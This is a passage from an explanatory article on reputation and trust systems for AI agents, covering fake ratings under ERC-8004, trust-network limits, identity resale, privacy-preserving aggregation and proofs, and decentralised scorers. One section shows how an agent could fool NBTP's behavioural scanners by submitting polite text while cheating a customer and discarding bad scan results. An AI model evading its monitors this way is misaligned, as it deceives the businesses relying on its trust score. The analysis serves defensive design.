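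The standard's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, so one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an agent's owner could still add top ratings from other accounts. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of extra ratings of 100 that it needs to reach a target *t* is:

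*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, since (4 × 85 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 90. An agent with 400 ratings averaging 85 would need 200, which would cost about $0.54 in fees on Base, but few agents have close to 400 ratings. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The calculation covers only labels that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100 and have at least ten ratings. Using a median or another robust average would make large jumps harder, but it offers little protection to an agent with two or three ratings.

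Xiong and colleagues accepted either a payment proof or a reference to a specific task as evidence of an interaction. Almost no ratings had either. Raters might have been real customers who hadn't attached evidence, so the researchers also checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This test could overcount customers, because a payment to anybody counts. It could also miss customers who paid from one account and rated from another, or who used a free service.

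The comparison of costs and gains is the least convincing part of the study. The median cost of manipulation on Base, $0.0027, is the fee for a single rating. The study compares it with the $0.70 that the median paid agent had received, which is 259 times as much. But the $0.70 is all the money the researchers could trace to the agent, and they don't know how much a better score would have added. Manipulation is clearly very cheap, but with so little money at stake, many owners may have had little reason to bother.

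### When a shared first funder is misleading

A new blockchain account can't normally pay transaction fees until somebody sends it currency. If one account was the first to send currency to 20 others, a single person may well control all 20. Xiong and colleagues grouped raters by following chains of first payments back to a common source, and merged groups across blockchains.

Unrelated people can also share a first funder. Exchanges often pay withdrawals from a few accounts of their own, so two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts would have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send currency on a blockchain) as funders because these may be shared infrastructure, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Customers of an agent platform that gives each new user a little currency for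 fees would look suspicious for the same reason. The study doesn't estimate how many flagged raters are false alarms.

Some of the groups are hard to explain as coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of those 21,863 ratings gave exactly 70 points. A supplier should not count these as 20 independent opinions, but they are not necessarily fraudulent, because an automated monitoring service might produce the same pattern. Among agents on that blockchain that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the typical agent's score by about nine points, which would be odd if the accounts were promoting their own agents. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which looks much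 more like manipulation.

The clearest case on Base is a group of 80 accounts that each gave 100 points to ten agents. All but one never made another transaction. A single operator had funded them all through a smart contract, so the filter, which excludes contracts, would have missed them. The researchers found the operator by separately tracing the contract's transactions. A cheat could also fund each new account by withdrawing money from a large exchange. Ignoring exchanges would protect their honest customers but let these fakes through, while including exchanges would remove both.

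The payment proofs also raise doubts about the filter. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and the filter flags 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a sign that a payment proof means little, since nobody checks it. But they also found that 669 of the ratings cite a payment code that matches a real transaction, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. The raters may have copied other people's codes or paid themselves. They may also have been genuine customers of one platform, since all but one of the 669 payments went through the same escrow service. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the escrow payments don't identify which agent the customer was paying.

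The true share of agents without an honest rating may therefore be lower than the last row of the table shows, if the filter caught many exchange customers, or higher, if many cheats funded their accounts separately. The near-total lack of evidence and the tiny cost of a rating don't depend on the filter.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each group of accounts with the same funder, instead of counting every account separately. This is safer than deleting the group, because a mistake only reduces an honest rater's weight. It would still be unfair to thousands of customers of one exchange if they had to share a single vote. A shared funder seems to justify looking more closely at the timing and scores of a group's ratings, but not discarding them automatically.

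### The standard's defence

Ethereum's draft standard ERC-8004 warns about Sybil attacks and does not promise that its average rating will resist fakes. It describes its contribution as making ratings public in a common format and says, "We expect many players to build reputation systems". In the version now in use, anyone requesting an average must specify whose ratings to include.

This is a reasonable defence, and it fits Cheng and Friedman's theorem, because a list of chosen raters makes the rule asymmetric. A supplier that trusts three inspection companies can read only their ratings, so 10,000 fakes will make no difference. A supplier without such a list has to find a scorer that has one. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which calculates its own score for agents on Base, but they found that the wider system of rating the raters had yet to appear. A scorer also can't make up for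 the shortage of real ratings.

The registry has grown a lot since May. ASPERN, a commercial data service, counted 2,358,039 registrations on Ethereum-compatible blockchains around the end of November 2026, with 2,064,703 distinct owners. ASPERN's *Counterparty check* gave 620,765 registrations on 14 October, and its *Overview* gave 941,317 a week later under a slightly different label. The growth is hard to measure because part of the rise may reflect wider coverage or a new way of counting.

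In ASPERN's latest count, ten accounts had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings. Only about a tenth of the registered agents had any rating, and 92% of those had only one rater each. For agents with a single rater, the scorer's choice of mean, median or Beta model hardly matters.

An unrated agent may still be doing useful work. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June. It labels most of them "zombies" because 95% had no recorded client. Readers replied that agents may do most of their business elsewhere, and OB-David agreed this was a serious limitation, partly because Ethereum's fees are high.

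Xiong and colleagues reported their results to the standard's proposers and recommended changes for its next revision, including fixed scales for each label, a more robust average, and a link between each rating and a verifiable payment or task. Other contributors to the Ethereum developers' forum discussion of the standard propose separate layers on top of it, such as bonds that an agent forfeits if it fails.

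One such layer, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would keep a penalty on record even after somebody unlinks the offending identity from the agent's identities on other blockchains, which makes discarding an identity less useful. TAP would also halve the score of an agent with a single rating and give full weight only to agents with at least 1,024. An honest purchasing agent might need years to collect that many ratings, while a cheat could buy them on Base for about $2.76 at the median fee. Penalising agents for having few ratings therefore deters cheats only if ratings are expensive to fake.

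### Limiting the loss with a trust network

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest buyers can lose to fake identities, without trying to detect them. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to participants it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a stranger only if the links from the buyer to the stranger have enough unused trust.

In the paper's example, A and C are honest, and B is a cheat with four fake identities. Two links lead from the honest side to B's side, each with a capacity of 10. B can connect its fakes to one another with links of capacity 1,000 and have them praise each other endlessly. But a payment from an honest buyer to any of the fakes has to cross one of the two links, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk, even if B creates 10,000 fakes. Mathematicians call the two links a cut, and the flow across a cut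 can't exceed its capacity.

If A pays $10 to one of the fakes, AgentValve reserves $10 of capacity on every link along the route. That capacity becomes available again if A gives positive or neutral feedback, and disappears permanently if A complains. After two complaints about $10 payments, honest buyers have lost $20 and B's side can't receive anything more from them, even if B creates more fakes.

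B can raise the limit by behaving well, because positive feedback from a buyer creates capacity. It could deliver good work until the two links were worth 500 each, and then take 1,000. Fake identities don't speed this up, because only honest buyers can extend the trust that B needs. AgentValve offers roughly as little protection against a patient cheat as ordinary trust between people does.

Cheats can also attack as buyers. B could pay honest sellers through honest intermediaries and then complain, which would destroy trust that honest buyers need. AgentValve makes this expensive because B must first pay honest sellers and give them positive feedback to get links into the honest side, and because each route can have only a limited number of links. If the maximum is four, every dollar B has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest participants.

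The idea of limiting abuse with a network of trust is older than AI agents. Zhang and colleagues build on Bazaar, which applied it to fraud on centrally run marketplaces, and mention SumUp, which used it to limit fake votes. AgentValve runs the checks on a blockchain, so no marketplace has to keep the accounts. Anyone can search for a route on an ordinary computer, and a smart contract then checks that the route has enough capacity, so whoever found it doesn't need to be trusted.

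The researchers tested a prototype on a network drawn from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, along with artificial payments. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. The limit follows mathematically from the rules, so this result mainly shows that the software applies them correctly. It doesn't show how wisely real businesses would extend trust. Attacks designed to destroy honest capacity did as much damage as the theory allows. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for an £8,000 order but a lot for a small purchase.

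AgentValve relies on participants called TrustRoots, which are assumed to be honest and whose links form the initial network. A new seller pays a TrustRoot a fee for its first incoming link, and a new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot. The fee resembles the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discussed. A cheat can also buy links for its fake identities, so the protection depends on how much capacity the fee buys. Somebody also has to appoint the TrustRoots. They don't score anyone, but a dishonest one could sell links cheaply to cheats.

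The machine-parts supplier couldn't use AgentValve as it stands, because AgentValve protects buyers who pay before delivery, and the supplier wants to deliver first and collect the money later. The same arithmetic would work for credit if suppliers extended the trust, but Zhang and colleagues designed and tested the system for payments. AgentValve would also give the supplier a limit for each buyer, based on the supplier's own links, rather than a score of 82 that means the same to everybody. An honest newcomer with no links would have a limit of zero, the same as a fake.

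### Buying a good record

A cheat that buys a trusted identity doesn't need to create fake ones or spend time earning trust. In AgentValve, it would inherit every link that honest participants had extended to the previous owner.

An agent's identity is easy to sell under ERC-8004 because it is a token of the same type as digital collectibles, so its owner can transfer it through existing marketplaces. According to Xiong and colleagues, a transfer clears the address where the agent receives payments, and the new owner has to set their own. The agent's ratings stay with its number.

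Some sales are legitimate. If a company sells its whole purchasing business, with the same staff and software, the old record is still informative. But a good record is worth more to a cheat than to an honest newcomer. The newcomer would pay at most the £600 in dues that the record saves it. A cheat that could use the record to obtain £8,000 of castings on credit would pay up to £8,000, and more if it could order from several suppliers before the first one complained. Cheats can therefore outbid honest buyers when suppliers can't see that an identity has been sold.

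On a public blockchain the supplier can see every transfer of the token, so it could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer. This would do little harm to honest users. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities registered to it, apparently to distribute them to users. A new user who received an identity this way would lose no ratings if the agent had none yet.

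But a seller can easily avoid a visible transfer. It can hand over the private key that controls the token, although the buyer then has to trust it not to keep a copy. A smart contract can also hold the token, and the seller can transfer control of the contract. The supplier couldn't treat every such contract as suspicious, because legitimate platforms use them too. One that Xiong and colleagues examined, UniAgent, holds 1,243 identities in a shared contract. Or the owner can sell the company that owns the agent, and the blockchain will show no change at all. (An operator can also replace the model behind its agent without selling anything, and the record will look just as continuous.)

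A company register may show that a business has a new owner, but often only after a delay. Until then, the supplier could ask the operator to sign a dated statement that control of the agent has not changed since the earliest record it relies on. The statement might be false, but the supplier would then have a named company to sue.

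## Sharing records without exposing confidential data

Most of the protections described so far need detailed records. A receipt that names both parties, the price, the due date and a sequence number is much harder to fake or hide than one that reads "completed". But the foundry and the buyer have commercial reasons to keep those details private. *AgentReputation* lists the trade-off between privacy and verification among its open challenges, and each known remedy gives up some privacy for stronger verification, or some verification for more privacy.

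### What conduct records reveal

A competitor of the buyer that could read all 847 session records would learn who the buyer's suppliers are from the names of the 14 organisations. The amounts and dates would show how much the buyer orders, and a sudden doubling in castings might reveal a new product months before its launch. The session times would show when the buyer's factory is open. A burst of anomalous sessions followed by two days with none would suggest a security incident that the buyer hasn't announced. The foundry is exposed too, because the records contain its prices.

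A personal assistant's record is even more sensitive. If an agent collects a prescription every month, books a table for two on Fridays and stops buying groceries for a fortnight, its record reveals its owner's health, relationships and holidays.

Some confidential data leaks even if nobody shares the contents of the records. AgentLair has a public query that shows who has reported on an agent. Pico points out that the query reveals no personal information or raw events, but for a purchasing agent, the answer is roughly a list of its suppliers with dates. Although the organisations appear as account codes, anyone who learns a foundry's code can look for that foundry in every agent's list.

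### Why hashing protects little

AgentLair hashes the parameters of the tool calls that agents report to it, such as the amount of an order, and describes the result as "we see shapes, not content". Hashing does not guarantee that the parameters stay confidential, because someone could guess them.

Anyone can hash every likely input and look for a match, even though nobody can run the hash function backwards. An order of up to £100,000 has only 10 million possible values in pence, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds. Adding the supplier's name and the date, with 2,000 possible foundries and 365 dates, raises the number of combinations to about 7 trillion, which a good graphics card can still try in under an hour.

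In a 2024 post, staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, made the same point about Social Security numbers, whose hashes a computer can now reverse in seconds. They also explained that the same input always gives the same hash, so the hash works as a permanent label even if nobody guesses the input. The company Nomi hashed the identifiers of shoppers' phones, and the FTC complained that each hash still persistently identified one device. Similarly, an observer who sees one hashed supplier name 60 times knows that the buyer has a favourite supplier.

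The usual fix is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the input so that an outsider can't test guesses. However, if each of the 14 organisations has its own key, the scorer can't tell when two of them are describing the same event. If they all share one key, any of them can uncover the others' data by testing guesses. A third option is to add a different long random number to each record, but this also stops repeated values from matching. The foundry can later prove what its record contained by revealing the number, but until then the supplier can't learn anything from the record.

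### Sharing only a summary

An organisation can instead keep its records and share a few totals. Pico suggests counts of anomalies, error patterns and how often the agent escalated to a human. This takes little effort and needs no cryptography, but the supplier has to trust each organisation's arithmetic as well as its honesty. The organisation could publish the root of a Merkle tree of its records so that an auditor could check the totals later, but the auditor would then see every record.

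Comparing two summaries can also reveal confidential data. Suppose the older agent's token shows 847 sessions, 14 organisations and an anomaly rate of 0.012 on Monday, then 861 sessions, 15 organisations and a rate of 0.019 on Friday. Those rates correspond to 10 and 16 anomalous sessions. If the original 14 organisations were idle that week, six of the agent's 14 sessions with its new partner were anomalous. A supplier that sees both tokens and knows who the new partner is can then learn about that company's trouble.

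Publishing coarser figures less often makes this subtraction harder. *Sandi* (2024), a design for holding message senders accountable, updates scores only at the end of a fixed period, such as a week or a month. Recipients see a level such as "medium" or "high" instead of the exact score, because a precise number could identify the sender. AgentLair's token contains exact counts and several scores, which together come close to identifying the agent. Rounding them would lose some of the detail a supplier needs to tell a careful agent from one that is only punctual, but few decisions depend on the difference between 847 sessions and "more than 500".

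### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Secure aggregation lets organisations publish a total without revealing their own figures. Each organisation splits its figure into random-looking pieces and sends each to a different server. In the following example, three organisations count the agent's late payments, and the arithmetic wraps round at 101, as hours on a clock do at 12.

| | Late payments | Piece for server A | Piece for server B |
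|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Haulier | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Printer | 2 | 14 | 89 |
| Total | 3 | 131, which wraps to 30 | 175, which wraps to 74 |

The foundry picked 37 at random and then chose 65 because 37 + 65 = 102, which wraps to 1. Servers A and B each receive only a random number. When the servers publish their totals, anybody can add 30 and 74 to get 104, which wraps to 3.

In this simple version, one dishonest reporter can ruin the total by submitting pieces that add up to 50, and neither server would detect it. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solves this by having each reporter attach a proof, also split into pieces, that its hidden figure lies within the permitted range. Checking the proofs is fast. Compared with a system with no privacy, Prio handled submissions 5.7 times more slowly when run on five servers around the world, while a system using conventional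 zero-knowledge proofs handled them 267 times more slowly. But the proof shows only that a figure is allowed, so if the permitted range is 0 to 5, a foundry with a grudge can still report 5 late payments instead of 1.

The IETF is turning this approach into a standard for two servers. The latest draft is *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, October 2026). The reporters' figures stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if both are. Either server can change the result by any amount or leave out reports, and the supplier has no records to check the result against. With secure aggregation, the supplier therefore has to trust two central scorers instead of one.

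The two servers must also be independent in practice. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both store their unencrypted pieces with the same cloud company, that company can combine them to recover the figures.

The protocol was designed for large populations, and a group of 14 organisations makes individual figures much harder to hide. If the agent's operator controls 13 of the reporters, it can subtract their figures from the total and read the foundry's. A dishonest server that chooses which reports to add together could also expose a reporter's figures by picking a batch that comes only from that reporter. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend authenticating reporters and refusing to publish totals for small batches. These measures work against a careless server, but a minimum of ten reports doesn't stop an operator whose 13 fake reporters pass authentication. Even the fact that the foundry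 sent a report may be revealing, so Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that reporters send one at regular intervals whether or not anything happened.

Totals also work better for averages than for warnings, because the worst result is always a particular organisation's private report. The protocol can count how many reporters fall into each band, and a scorer could use those counts to work out an approximate median or the worst result. But if 13 organisations are in the top band and one is in the bottom, the operator probably knows which customer it treated badly.

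Other designs calculate scores from encrypted ratings. In *Reputation Systems for Supply Chains* (2023), one party stores businesses' encrypted reputations and separate "engines" calculate the updates, so the storing party can't see who rated whom. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* describes an older scheme with two providers. One learns the ratings and whom they concern, and the other learns who the raters are. Raters can also check that the providers haven't invented or suppressed a rating, which the IETF's protocol doesn't offer. But the two providers can work out who gave each rating if they combine their data.

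Encryption cannot hide ratings that can be worked out from the result. *Design of Trusted Market Platforms using Permissioned Blockchains and Game Theory* (2020), which proposes a feedback system for companies' purchasing agents, notes that an average of exactly 0 or 1 reveals every rating, because all the buyers must have given the same one. This is harmless when all 14 buyers are pleased, but an agent with an average of 0 knows that every customer complained.

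### Differential privacy with fourteen organisations

The standard defence against working backwards from a result is to add random noise to it. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives, using a parameter ε (epsilon). No published result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one report from the foundry as with any other. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7. If the operator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the foundry had complained, the published figure could raise that estimate to at most 73%.

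Suppose each of the 14 organisations reports one anomaly rate between 0 and 1, and the scorer publishes the average. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how far one organisation can move the average. If the foundry changes its report from 0 to 1, the average moves by 1/14, or 0.071.
2. Divide by ε to get the scale of the noise, which is also 0.071 when ε = 1. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails on both sides.
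3. Multiply the scale by √2 to get the standard deviation, which is 0.101.

The anomaly rate in AgentLair's sample is 0.012, and the noise added to protect it is typically about eight times as large. If the true average is 0.012, the published rate has a 42% chance of falling below zero, so it is practically useless to the supplier.

The standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of organisations. It is 0.012 with 118 organisations and 0.0012 with about 1,180. Prio itself adds no noise, and the IETF draft suggests that each of the two servers add noise independently, so that the reporters are protected if at least one server is honest. If both servers add the full amount, the standard deviation for 14 organisations rises to 0.14.

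Publishing a score repeatedly weakens the protection, because anyone who collects many noisy versions of a figure can average out the noise. To keep the total ε at 1 over a year of weekly scores, the simplest accounting rule is to allot 1/52 to each week. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 5.3, while the rate itself can't exceed 1.

One way to reduce the noise is for the scorer to cap each organisation's rate at 0.05, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.005. A true average of 0.012 would then be visible, but the cap would hide frequent misbehaviour confined to one organisation. An agent that misbehaved in half its sessions with the foundry and in none elsewhere would have a true average of 0.036 but a capped average of 0.0036, so it would look better than an agent with a few harmless anomalies everywhere.

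The other way is to protect single sessions instead of whole organisations. One session can change the rate over all 847 by only 1/847, so the added noise has a standard deviation of just 0.0017 and the published rate is still useful. If the foundry appears in only one session, the guarantee covers it fully. But a customer with 400 sessions gets hardly any protection for its overall experience, because the guarantee weakens with each session it contributes.

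Differential privacy therefore seems better suited to statistics about many agents than to the score of one agent with 14 customers. A scorer could safely publish the typical rate of late payment across thousands of organisations, and the supplier could use that rate to judge whether two late payments in 800 orders is unusual.

### Proving that a score exceeds a threshold

If the supplier offers credit to agents with at least 75 points, it only needs to know whether an agent's score is high enough. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the score.

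Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and timed a working system for proofs of this kind. In its main example, one agent proves to another that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing that the amount is $7.35 million. The same method would work for a score of 82:

1. The scorer picks a secret random number *r* and calculates a commitment, C = 82·G + *r*·H, where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. It signs C and gives the agent C, the score and *r*.
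2. The agent shows the supplier the signed C. The supplier can't extract the score, because any score could have produced the same C with some other value of *r*.
3. The supplier subtracts 75·G from C. The result is a commitment to 82 − 75 = 7, although the supplier doesn't know that it is 7.
4. The agent proves that the hidden number lies between 0 and 255.

If the score were 70, the hidden number would be −5. The arithmetic wraps round at an enormous number, so −5 would become a number far above 255 and the agent couldn't produce a valid proof. For a number from 0 to 255, Gopalakrishna's software took 1.9 milliseconds to make a proof and 0.4 milliseconds to check it, and the proof was 480 bytes. Each proof also covers a fresh random number and the request it answers, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

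The supplier has to set its threshold in advance, because if it could ask about any threshold, it could find the exact score with seven questions by halving the range each time. In this example, though, the scorer could sign the statement "at least 75" without any advanced cryptography. The proof is worth the added complexity mainly when suppliers have different thresholds, or when they don't want the scorer to know which agents they are checking. Even then, as Gopalakrishna notes, an observer can see who asked for a proof and when.

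A greater weakness is that the proof doesn't show where the hidden number came from. In the example, the scorer signs the number, so the proof is as reliable as the score. But an operator that wants to prove from its own books that it pays fewer than 2% of invoices late can commit to any number it likes, and the proof will be valid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes to close it with trusted hardware. The hardware issues a statement identifying the program that read the number, and the statement and the proof refer to each other so that nobody can replace either one. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated hardware authority. The program must also connect directly to the accounting system over an encrypted channel, or the operator could feed it false figures. Even then, an operator can defeat the scheme by leaving an invoice out of the accounting system.

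A research centre, CCTI, is now working on this gap with £2.4 million from the British research agency ARIA. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes its work on binding data to its sources and on proving claims about the data without disclosing it. The paper's example is a supplier's agent that makes claims about finances and production based on confidential records. CCTI announced itself only in November 2026, and it says the idea that such proofs will help agents reach agreement is a hypothesis. The same cryptography can also prove that a scorer calculated an entire score correctly, which is a much larger computation than comparing two numbers.

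### Identities that can't be linked

If a person's assistant uses one identity everywhere, services such as a pharmacy and a restaurant can easily link the person's activity. Using a different identity for each service would prevent this, but no record would build up across services, and the assistant would look like a newcomer to each one. Pico gives the example of World ID, which can prove that an anonymous human stands behind an agent. It deliberately prevents different applications from linking that human's activity, so nobody can combine reports about the agent's conduct.

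*Sandi* offers a partial solution. Senders register with a central server and attach a tag to their messages. A recipient with a complaint forwards the tag to the server, which lowers the sender's score for the next period. The record accumulates, but recipients see only a coarse score level that many other senders share. However, the central server holds every sender's account and score, so this solution needs the sort of institution that decentralised reputation is supposed to remove.

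The right choice probably depends on who the agent works for. Suppliers can reasonably ask a company that wants ninety days' credit to use one identity with all of them. A person buying shampoo and paying at once shouldn't have to show the shop any history, because the shop takes almost no risk.

### Anonymous reporters

An anonymous report would better protect the foundry from retaliation, but it would be less useful to the supplier because it could come from a competitor or from the agent's own operator. The supplier also can't tell whether ten reports come from companies that share one monitoring vendor, so it can't reduce their combined weight. If the report is false, the agent's operator has nobody to answer or sue.

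One compromise is to have someone check the reports for dishonesty without knowing who wrote them, as monitors do with buyers' feedback in *Design of Trusted Market Platforms*. This should catch a buyer whose ratings follow a suspicious pattern, but it won't catch a single plausible lie. Alternatively, a third party could hold the names and release them only in a formal dispute, but the foundry would have to trust that party not to release them earlier.

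When an agent has few customers, cryptography may not keep their complaints anonymous. If the agent has paid only one invoice late, its operator knows who complained about late payment.

### Erasing a permanent record

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which conflicts with the design of blockchains and transparency logs, because they are built to prevent anyone from erasing records undetected. The right covers only data about people, so most of what one company records about another falls outside it. But a receipt may name an employee, and the account of a sole trader or a personal AI assistant may identify the person it belongs to.

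In its final guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises against storing personal data on a blockchain in general and states that technical impossibility doesn't excuse breaking the law. An ordinary hash usually doesn't protect the data enough. A keyed hash still counts as personal data, although nobody should be able to link it to the original once the key is gone. The EDPB most favours commitments that hide their contents perfectly, like the one in the threshold proof. Once the owner deletes the original data and the random number, the commitment left on the blockchain is useless. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), copies held by other parties must also be erased where necessary.

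MolTrust plans to use this approach for a system that checks whether marketplaces follow their own admission rules. The check counts the organisations that rely on a marketplace, which requires publishing data about them. Kroehl would put only keyed commitments to their identifiers on the ledger and keep the readable data elsewhere. To erase an organisation, MolTrust would destroy the key. The ledger would still show that nobody had altered the entry, but nobody could confirm whom it was about, so an auditor repeating an old count would have to take that entry on trust. Kroehl therefore overstates the result in writing that this achieves both permanent verifiability and the right to be forgotten. Kroehl also plans zero-knowledge proofs so that people can check the count without seeing the data. MolTrust hasn't built these yet, so for now privacy depends on the data-processing agreements that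 those who check the count must sign.

Erasure also gives dishonest operators an excuse for missing records. If receipt 412 is missing, the supplier can't tell whether a person exercised a legal right or the operator hid a bad deal. The log could keep the receipt's number and add a signed note that its contents were erased on request, but a cautious supplier might still assume the operator was hiding something. It would be better to leave people's names out of receipts from the start, since the supplier wants to know how the buyer's agent behaved and has no use for the name of the clerk who took delivery.

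The EDPB also prefers blockchains with controlled membership, and accepts public ones only where the purpose requires public access. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants strangers to be able to check a score. A public ledger of hashes and commitments would probably be easier to defend than a public ledger of ratings, provided that only companies considering a deal could see the receipts.

### Records shared among rivals

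Some of the 14 organisations may compete, and competition law often restricts what rivals may tell each other about prices, customers and volumes. If two foundries contribute exact order values to a shared log, each can track the other's prices. Reports of whether a buyer paid on time are less risky, especially if they omit amounts.

Pico is concerned instead with who runs the system. The essay asserts that Microsoft couldn't combine records across organisations without attracting antitrust scrutiny, and that customers of Google and Amazon wouldn't give such data to a competitor's subsidiary. Pico cites no legal authority for this and writes for a company that wants to combine the records itself. Still, a company would be sensible to hesitate before sending its suppliers' names to a firm that might compete with it. Secure aggregation could ease that worry if a buyers' trade association ran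 one server and a suppliers' association ran the other, since the two would have little reason to collude.

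## Recomputing a score without a central scorer

The two servers in secure aggregation keep the foundry's figures private, but the supplier has to accept their total without checking it. Several proposed designs let the supplier repeat some or all of the calculation. They differ in the resources they need and in what happens if the system's operator lies or disappears.

### One scorer signs the score

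In Hood's design, the scorer signs the score together with the time of calculation and any component scores. The supplier can check the signature with almost no effort, and the scorer doesn't learn which buyer the supplier is considering.

theCUBE Research recommends local checks of this kind because they work when the registry is offline and involve no fee per query. But under Hood's 30-second limit for purchases, the supplier would run out of usable scores half a minute after the scorer disappeared. It could accept day-old scores instead, at the risk of missing an agent that began misbehaving that morning.

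A dishonest scorer is a worse problem than a missing one. Hood concedes that a compromised scorer can issue any score for any agent, and that the protocol can't prevent this. Suggested remedies include consulting several scorers and recording every issued score in a transparency log. If a scorer raised a paying customer's score from 60 to 82 overnight, the log would show the change to a rival, but not whether the customer deserved it.

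Publishing the formula makes a scorer easier to check. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, a draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, gives agents up to 1,000 points for their last 90 days of work. The formula counts browser tasks that passed verification and payments that settled without a dispute or refund:

400 × (share of tasks that passed) × (tasks / 100, at most 1) + 600 × (share of payments that settled) × (payments / 50, at most 1)

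The agent in Stone's sample certificate passed 76 of 80 tasks and settled 38 of 40 payments, so its score should be:

400 × 0.95 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 304 + 456 = 760

The certificate gives a score of 759 and lists the payment part as 455 in one place and 456 in another. One point hardly matters, but repeating the sum reveals the error, which checking the signature would not have done.

The published formula also has a more serious fault that anyone can find. For up to 50 attempted payments, the number of attempts cancels out, so an agent gets 12 points for each settled payment however many others failed. An agent with 38 settled payments gets 456 points whether it attempted 38 or 50, so a dozen disputes or refunds can leave its score unchanged. A secret formula could have the same fault for years without any outsider noticing.

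Stone's signature method undermines the claim that third parties can verify certificates without trusting the issuer. It uses HMAC, in which the same secret key makes and checks a signature. A supplier would need that key to check a certificate, and could then use it to forge others. An ordinary public-key signature would solve this. To check the counts of tasks and payments, an auditor would have to ask SwarmScore for its transaction logs, which might be lost if the company closed.

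### Several scorers measure the agent

A supplier can protect itself against one dishonest scorer by asking five scorers and using the median score, provided that they don't all rely on the same reports. Three of the five would then have to collude to choose the result.

Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, divides the measuring among independent services called oracle scanners. (An oracle, in this sense, is whoever supplies a computer system with facts about the outside world.) The supplier's own software then calculates the trust figure:

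1. The agent sends some text to a scanner, with proof that it has computed about a million hashes. This takes a fraction of a second but makes bulk requests more expensive.
2. The scanner rates the text from 0 to 1 for incoherence, hallucination and "alignment friction", and signs the ratings.
3. The agent adds its own signature and broadcasts the result.
4. The supplier's software checks both signatures and updates its trust figure for the agent. A bad scan cuts the figure by up to 40%, and a run of clean scans slowly raises it.

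Pelto describes the scanners as reaching a majority consensus, but a single registered scanner can produce a valid rating of an agent. The scanners have to agree only in a test every five minutes, when they all rate the same text and the network excludes any whose ratings differ from the majority's by more than 0.05. A bribed scanner could answer these tests honestly and lie about its client. The network partly protects against this by capping an agent's score at 0.6 unless at least three scanners have rated it, and full trust starts at 0.7.

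A bigger weakness is that the agent controls the evidence. It chooses the text that the scanner sees, so it could submit polite, coherent messages while cheating the foundry. It also broadcasts the results itself, so it can apparently discard a bad result and try another scanner. The penalty for missing scans begins only after two missed periods, and any valid result resets the count.

The scanning also has to be almost continuous. At the default rate, an agent's trust halves in under 12 minutes without a new scan. Even at the slowest rate Pelto lists, an agent with perfect trust would fall below 0.4 in about two and a half hours and have to pass the entry test again, so a purchasing agent that works office hours would start every morning in quarantine.

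If one scanner disappears, the others can carry on, but no agent can reach full trust if fewer than three remain. If they all disappear, trust fades at half the usual rate. The supplier can later repeat its own calculation only if it kept the signed results, and Pelto doesn't require anyone to keep them for more than ten minutes. Scanners must not keep the text longer than they need it, which protects the agent's business but also prevents anyone from repeating a disputed scan.

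Pelto describes the scanners as trusted third parties and the system as not fully peer-to-peer. Somebody also has to decide which scanners to register.

### Anyone can replay a public log

If the records are open, the supplier can recompute the score itself rather than trust someone else's calculation. Cairn, the rating platform from Chard and colleagues, keeps its ratings in an append-only log and uses a deterministic scoring rule, so the same ratings always produce the same score. Replaying the log therefore reproduces the scorer's state exactly. Anyone can look up the ratings behind a score without an account.

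For example, an agent might receive eight perfect ratings on Monday and a zero from the foundry on Thursday. Using Cairn's rule, with its three-day half-life, the supplier would calculate the score on Thursday as follows:

1. Start with α and β at 1 and add Monday's ratings, which gives α = 9 and β = 1.
2. Halve the evidence to allow for three days, which gives α = 5 and β = 1.
3. Add the foundry's zero, which gives α = 5 and β = 2, and a mean of 5/7, or 0.714.
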